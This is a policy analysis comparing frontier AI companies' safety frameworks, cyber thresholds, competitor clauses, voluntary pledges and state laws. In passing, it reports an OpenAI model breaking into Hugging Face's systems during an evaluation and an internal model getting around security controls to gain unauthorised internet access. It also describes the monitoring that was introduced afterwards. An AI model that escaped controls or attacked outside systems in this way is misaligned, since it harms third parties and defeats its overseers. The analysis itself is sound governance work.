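Some of the gaps between frameworks are smaller than they look. Meta considers automated AI research when testing for other dangers, because it could make a model more capable, but does not treat it as a danger in itself. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, but lists them as a subject for further research.

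*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 gave more than minimal reasons for excluding a risk. Cohere said it left out autonomy and self-replication because research on them was still too immature. No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

### Three approaches to cyberattacks

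Cyberattacks are a good subject for comparing definitions because almost every company names them as a risk. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a February 2026 report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, described an "emerging industry consensus" on the core cyber thresholds. That consensus is hard to find in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

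OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds by what a model can do. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical level in either of two ways:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
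- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Google DeepMind defines its threshold for cyberattacks by harm. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reached the critical level if it gave attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1 (2026) still has a critical level for cyberattacks. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it considers how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks.

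Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, and Anthropic planned to decide on a threshold in a later version. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The list no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 2.2 covered.

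A simple calculation shows how OpenAI and Google DeepMind could disagree about the same model. The expected harm a model adds is roughly the number of attempted attacks, times the increase in each attack's chance of success, times the damage from each successful attack.

1. Suppose a model can break into well-protected systems by itself, but only ten groups in the world would use it for that, and they already succeed 80% of the time. Each makes one attempt a year, and a success does $50 million of damage. If the model raises their success rate to 90%, the additional expected harm is 10 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $50 million a year.
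2. Suppose another model cannot find new flaws but is good at helping amateurs attack badly protected hospitals and small firms. If 2,000 gangs make one attempt each, their success rate rises from 10% to 20%, and a success does $5 million of damage, the additional expected harm is 2,000 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $1 billion a year.

The first model is at OpenAI's Critical level, but Google DeepMind might not consider $50 million severe. The second is below OpenAI's Critical level, though it may well be High, and there is a much stronger case that it exceeds Google DeepMind's threshold. The numbers are invented, and Google DeepMind's threshold includes no figure for "severe".

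Google DeepMind's definition is in one sense the better one, because it is based on harm, which is what people ultimately care about. But applying it requires estimating how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how quickly defenders will respond. An outside expert can test a model against a well-protected browser without knowing any of this, so OpenAI's definition is easier to check, even though "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument.

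The companies' published labels are not comparable, so they don't show which company's model is better at hacking. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, puts the model at the cyber "alert threshold", an early warning, but below the critical level. OpenAI has treated some of its models as High since February 2026.

Companies also choose different baselines when they measure how much a model helps someone. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework used a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic uses a world with the best AI models of 2023. Amazon uses publicly available research and tools, so its baseline rises as public tools improve. A model that crossed Amazon's threshold this year might not cross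 it next year, even if it were just as dangerous.

### The Astra case

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026. Its August 7 notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

The evidence became stronger over the next few weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks based on known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, or zero-days. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.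 On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. This was less than a year and a half after OpenAI published the 2025 framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, had described the threshold as "extremely high".

OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. It applied this rule to Astra while the result was still uncertain. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools.

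OpenAI slowed down partly because of the threshold and partly because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on August 28. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face breach, so the framework accounts for some of the extra controls on Astra but not the whole delay.

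The other two companies' current policies would have required less if they had built the same model.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | High and Critical levels | One critical level, with an earlier alert | None |
| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Nothing specific to cyberattacks |
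| During development | Safeguards for a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it | Adequate security for the weights | Nothing specific to cyberattacks |

At Google DeepMind, a result like the one on August 7 would probably have set off the alert, and the company would then have had to assess how close the model was to the critical level. If the model had reached that level, Google DeepMind would have needed safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The company could have considered what other public models can do when judging whether those safeguards were sufficient. If a competitor's model had been just as capable and had few safeguards, Google DeepMind could have argued that its own release added little risk.

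Google DeepMind requires these safeguards only for external release, not for internal use or further development. During development it would have had to protect the weights. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the new version raises the recommended standard for this, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But protecting the weights from theft does not necessarily keep the model from attacking other people's computers during a test, as happened to Hugging Face. Google DeepMind's rules on automated research and misalignment do cover high-risk internal use, but only if a model crosses one of their thresholds.

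The hacking ability alone would not have triggered any requirement under Anthropic's policy. The closest of the policy's four thresholds covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage. A model as good at hacking as Astra might cross that threshold if Anthropic relied on it heavily. The Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months would then have to describe the model's capabilities, Anthropic's monitoring and the level of risk. If Anthropic determined that an internal model posed significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier models, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days.

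Anthropic could still have done everything OpenAI did. It says it would strongly consider a pause even where its policy doesn't require one, and it has a separate compliance document for laws such as California's, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks. The lack of a threshold is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is careless about hacking. But people outside the company have no published rule they could use to predict its response or cite in a complaint if it does nothing.

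OpenAI's rule gave them one, although OpenAI also judged its own compliance. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first notice, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the release was at the Critical level. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber features. OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on testing, but it decided itself that its safeguards were good enough.

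The rule may soon change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI said it needed an approach that covered training as well as release and better reflected what future models could do.

### How one company's thresholds changed

Anthropic's framework has changed a lot over nine versions while keeping its name. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to tests specified in advance and to a sixfold safety margin in scale between current models and a dangerous capability. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced those tests with a requirement to make a convincing case that a model was far enough from each threshold, arguing that its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance. In February 2026 it also stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models would need, and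 asked instead for strong arguments that the risk was low.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often:

1. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.
2. In March 2025 it divided this into two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.
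3. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, with a test of whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.
4. In April it explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in how productive researchers are.
5. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

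The last two meanings of "twice as fast" differ greatly. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because research also needs computing power and time.

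The current threshold is also much higher than the lower 2025 threshold. Crossing the current one requires either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress for reasons that probably include automation. A model that could replace only an entry-level researcher would have crossed the lower 2025 threshold but not the current one.

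This change took effect two weeks after Anthropic reported trouble applying the old rule. On February 10, 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was fixing a bad definition or avoiding one that its next model would meet. Some of the old protection remains. The old rule required Anthropic to make a written case about the danger of misalignment when a model reached the threshold, and Anthropic now discusses that danger in its Risk Reports.

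Anthropic at least publishes the changes to its safety framework and gives reasons for them. When it reviewed its first year under the framework, it admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may be a good reason, but the framework does little to constrain Anthropic if the company can change a rule after breaking it.

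Other changes are harder to defend. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

### What outside scores can compare

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure these differences. Their organisation, SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, from 0% if the framework did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises earned more credit than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers made the first assessments and two others checked them for consistency. The overall score gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

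| Company | Elements that METR found, out of 9 | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The six companies that have every element on METR's list score from 18% to 34%, so frameworks with the same elements can differ greatly in substance. Magic has more of the elements than NVIDIA but scores lower. Scores are low overall partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience.

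Competitors' existing promises are a better measure of what an AI company could do now. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company with the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where a company with the best existing provisions would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Most companies could therefore promise a good deal more by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

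The scores are less useful for ranking companies. G42 came third, and the paper discloses that SaferAI helped write its framework. Meta and Google DeepMind are one point apart, which means little when every score involves judgment. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also ranks Google DeepMind higher in its AI Safety Index. These graders also consider things like published safety research, while Stelling and colleagues looked only at what the frameworks promise. Meta does better on that test because its framework describes specific threat scenarios.

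A company's written promises may also be a poor guide to what it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company with a short document would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises would score well. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores don't show whether a threshold is in the right place either, because a company gets credit for defining one even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

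Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores were one point apart, though at the time OpenAI had a cyber threshold that required safeguards during development and Anthropic had only a plan to investigate. A reader would have learned almost nothing from the scores about what either company would do with a model like Astra.

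## Does the license problem carry over to safety frameworks?

The license problem only partly carries over. Regulators and auditors have much the same trouble reading safety frameworks as companies had reading licenses, but hardly anyone has to pick a framework from a list or combine two of them. The closest counterpart to license incompatibility is the competitor clause, which lets a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, so one company's weak safeguards can give another a reason to weaken its own.

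### Choosing, combining and reading

The table applies the three complaints about licenses to four groups that might use safety frameworks.

| | Choosing | Combining | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | No, because it can write its own requirements | Partly, if it wants to estimate the risk from the whole industry | Yes |
| Auditor | No | Seldom, because an audit usually tests one company against its own text | Yes |
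| Smaller developer | A little, when it writes its first framework | No | Only the frameworks it wants to borrow from |
| Customer | No, because it chooses a model, not a framework | No | Yes, if it wants to compare companies' safety |

A smaller developer choosing a safety framework has an easier choice than a programmer choosing a license, because it can take parts from several frameworks. OpenAI did this in 2025, noting that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that it had drawn on Meta's framework for its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. A programmer who combined parts of two licenses would create a third, which might conflict with both.

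Combining safety frameworks is rarely a problem because a company can usually meet all their requirements at once. If one document requires tests every six months and another every three, a company can test every three months and satisfy both. Rules can conflict when one requires disclosure and another requires secrecy. Anthropic allows for this by reserving the right to remove material from its published reports if export controls or national security rules forbid publication.

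A regulator that wants to know the total risk from AI has to combine the companies' risk assessments. It can't simply add them up, because the companies measure against different baselines.

The complaint about how much there is to read carries over best. A large software product contains far more licenses than there are safety frameworks, but each company now publishes several documents. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Anthropic also publishes a compliance document, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on a single threat model, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

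A lawyer who has read the MIT License knows the terms of every project that uses it, but reading one safety framework helps much less with understanding the next. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and puts Meta's in a separate table, because Meta starts from harmful outcomes and most of the others start from what a model can do. The paper found no authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

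### Where the comparison breaks down

A license binds its users, so its author can add conditions without having to follow them, and the usual complaint is that licenses contain too many. Because a safety framework binds the company that wrote it, the company has an incentive to leave conditions out, and the greater danger is that it will include too few.

Programmers also benefit from using a common license because it makes code easier to share. A developer who picks the MIT License can exchange code with a huge number of other projects. A company that copied OpenAI's thresholds word for word would gain nothing comparable.

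Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the market rewards good safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how, when recruits joined because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account, but competition for staff could plausibly spread good practices this way. It gives companies a reason to copy a popular safeguard, though not to define their thresholds in the same words.

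Frameworks also change much faster than licenses. Version 2 of the GPL went 16 years without a successor, whereas Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's August report lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. A reader comparing the two reports therefore has to work out whether a difference comes from the models or from the thresholds.

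OpenAI's framework has lasted longer, but it has not aged well. In August 2026 the company said that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The most important difference is who suffers from a bad document. If a program has an awkward license, other developers can avoid it, and its author loses users. People can't protect themselves from a weak safety framework by avoiding the company's products. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, even though Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's safety rules.

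### How competitor clauses work

Competitor clauses depend on an argument about marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's model adds to existing risk. If a rival has released a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack, attackers can use it when another company's model refuses, so those refusals prevent little harm.

This argument is reasonable for misuse if attackers can easily switch to an equally capable model. It is much weaker for accidents. If two companies' models each escape from a test and attack somebody's computers, the second attack causes further damage, however careless the first company was.

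OpenAI has the most explicit clause for lowering safeguards. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, subject to three limits:

- OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
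- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's framework already allowed it to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, whatever its rivals did, and it later released Astra at that level. The framework's clause about rivals' releases concerns how strong the safeguards have to be. Fortune (2025) was therefore a little misleading when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

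OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it makes the more routine judgment of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three limits do not expressly apply to that judgment, and OpenAI does not promise to announce how much the baseline affected it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework's sections on safeguards for not specifying a level of assurance. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival's model has lowered the standard.

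Anthropic's clauses work in the other direction. Instead of starting with strong safeguards and permitting reductions, Anthropic starts with more modest promises and adds to them in certain circumstances. An appendix to the February 2026 version describes three:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
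- If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In that version, a model counted as "highly capable" only if it could fit two years of AI progress into one, which is a demanding standard. The appendix also leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Neither promise to delay would apply in that situation.

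Google DeepMind's framework has a looser condition. The company states that its measures are effective only if other developers provide similar protection. This is true of many safeguards against misuse, but outsiders cannot predict from it what the company would do if other developers failed to provide that protection.

### How two clauses can lower both companies' safeguards

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to break its rules for both to end up with weaker safeguards. Suppose that all the companies involved are close to automating AI research:

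1. A third company releases a model that can do the work of top AI researchers, with weak safeguards.
2. OpenAI confirms this and announces that it will require less protection for its own model, though still more than the third company provides.
3. Anthropic has a similar model. It is not in the lead, and not all its competitors have strong safeguards, so it has not promised to delay. It argues that its model adds little to the existing risk, and releases it with weaker protection than it recommends for the industry.
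4. OpenAI's safety group assesses the company's next model against a baseline that now includes Anthropic's.

If the third company later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to strengthen its own enough to remain more protective, but the clause does not expressly require OpenAI to restore its original safeguards.

The limits would slow this process. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival it cites. If two companies had the same clause and accurate information, they could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because the less protective one would have no weaker rival to cite.

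But companies don't have accurate information about each other's defences. Suppose two companies each block 90% of dangerous requests, and each underestimates the other's rate by ten percentage points. One believes its rival blocks 80%, so it lowers its own rate to 82%. The rival mistakes that for 72% and drops to 74%, and the first company responds by dropping to 66%. If each company receives 1,000 dangerous requests, the total number that get through rises from 200 to 600, and each company thinks it is the more careful one. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that both companies consider each cut too small to matter. OpenAI's rule that it must rigorously confirm a rival's weakness is meant to prevent such mistakes.

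Anthropic's limits mostly require disclosure and approval. It promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules would make a weak decision more visible, but they don't include a promise like OpenAI's to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. OpenAI's promise would provide little protection, however, if the rival had almost no safeguards.

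### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the beginning. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened the clause to cover any situation where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also try to persuade the US government to act.

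Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework dropped the general commitment to pause and moved protection against theft of model weights by hostile states from the company's own plans to its recommendations for the industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones, but now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

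Anthropic called this a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also considered fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid". Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

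Another reason for the change, GovAI reports, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force the company into very costly measures or a pause. Anthropic can now admit that a risk is high without automatically having to stop.

GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They compared three options for a company that could not implement adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, invoke the escape clause and be tempted to understate the added risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third, and pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use.

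They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning that could have pushed governments to act, and they doubted that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more. In their view, Anthropic could have made more promises that it would keep whatever its rivals did, such as having a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

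Some critics thought Anthropic had let people believe its pause commitment was firmer than it was. Others argued that the commitment had been firmer than the company later suggested. In either case, the revision gave people a reason to trust the company's next promise less.

A deeper objection is that the world may not be safer if Anthropic keeps up with the leaders. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's efforts to lead push other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that the standard it sets is "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but believes the company's record justifies the strategy. If Mowshowitz is right, the world would lose less from an Anthropic pause than the company assumes, and the case for dropping the commitment is weaker.

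Later events complicate Anthropic's argument too. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and not a response to a security incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized internet access. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

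A leading company can therefore stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. But a delay of a month or two is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the old policy. The delay was also voluntary, so Anthropic can resume whenever it likes.

GovAI had argued that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay does so, proposing a law that would include limits on the pace of AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for companies to act together on pace and for governments to change the companies' incentives.

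### The case for different frameworks

While the science is young, it helps for companies to try different methods. GovAI warned the industry not to settle on one approach too early, and recent experience supports this. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to computing costs, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A detailed industry standard agreed in 2025 would probably not have required such monitoring.

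Companies can also copy what works elsewhere. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. If the method is as good as Anthropic believes, its rivals have a reason to adopt it.

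But people can learn from these experiments only if they can compare the results. If one company reports fewer dangerous models than another, it may have better safeguards or just a higher threshold for calling a model dangerous. The market also won't remove bad frameworks as it might remove bad licenses. The OSI could let unpopular licenses fade away because much of the harm fell on the people who wrote them, whereas a weak framework can survive for years while the risk falls on others. Experimentation is a good reason to let companies use different tests and safeguards, but a poor reason to let each decide what counts as dangerous.

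## Have pledges and laws brought the frameworks closer together?

Pledges and laws have led AI companies to write about the same subjects, but not to agree on when a model is dangerous. Three American states now share a definition of catastrophic risk, and companies have published new documents to match. The laws still let each company choose its own capability thresholds, and the frameworks differ most on those thresholds.

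### Three sets of voluntary commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments do not mention safety frameworks or capability thresholds. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

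In Seoul in May 2024, companies restated all eight and added the safety framework. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It also promises not to develop or release a model if it cannot keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

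The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards, or the setting where people will use it, so it allows both OpenAI's capability-based cyber threshold and Google DeepMind's harm-based one. Under the text, thresholds should also be checkable, which is harder with a harm-based one.

The frameworks were due by a summit in France in February 2025. That month Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined the commitments, according to MLex (2025). Eight of the twenty signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung, were still not on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks.

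The third set comes from the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. In 2023, during the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains how organisations report on the code's 11 actions by answering standard questions about risk assessment, incident reporting and similar practices. Reporting began in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that, of the first 20 organisations analysed, few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their safeguards worked in practice.

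A second version of the questions, released in May 2026, distinguishes organisations that develop models from those that build applications and those that use AI, so each can focus on the relevant questions. The OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list at launch. Standard questions make answers easier to compare, but a company can answer them all without meeting any particular level of safety.

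The three sets overlap a good deal. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed up to all three, so each has promised to report on its security and risk assessment in three different forms.

### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they took from the wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

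The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores it reports can't average that much.) Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Several also develop few models, so they have fewer weights to protect.

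The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or images received full credit. The eight companies that made such content averaged 84%.

The scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The study does not compare signatories with companies that signed nothing.

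A shared text can leave people unsure what they have agreed to. The companies committed to "protecting children", for example, without defining it. Meta got the point for working with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and initially agreed on only 76% of the 480 scores. If people can't agree on whether a company has kept a promise, signing the same promise does little to bring companies' practices closer together.

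### What the laws require

The table compares three state laws with the European Union's code of practice. The code is voluntary, but it sets out how companies can meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The state laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| | Who is covered | Catastrophic or systemic risk | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audit |
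|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million need a framework | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | None |
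| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of the most advanced models. Only large ones need audits | Same figures as California | Accounts differ: 15 days or 72 hours | Every year, from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with models trained with at least 10^25 operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Broader: also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |

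New York's bill (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's definition of catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) almost word for word. Both definitions cover only deaths, injuries or damage that involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

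New York's law was originally quite different from California's. It banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's.

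California's law is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual audits, a 72-hour reporting deadline and the ability to shut a model down completely. The states therefore moved closer together mainly by dropping their strictest provisions. Illinois, however, requires annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the notable difference from the other two laws.

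The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national standard. For large companies this is mostly right, because they can meet all three states' duties at once. A company that reports within 72 hours meets both California's and New York's deadlines, and one that pays for an Illinois audit breaks no rule elsewhere. Sources disagree on the Illinois deadline. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* gives 72 hours, while *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, gives 15 days.

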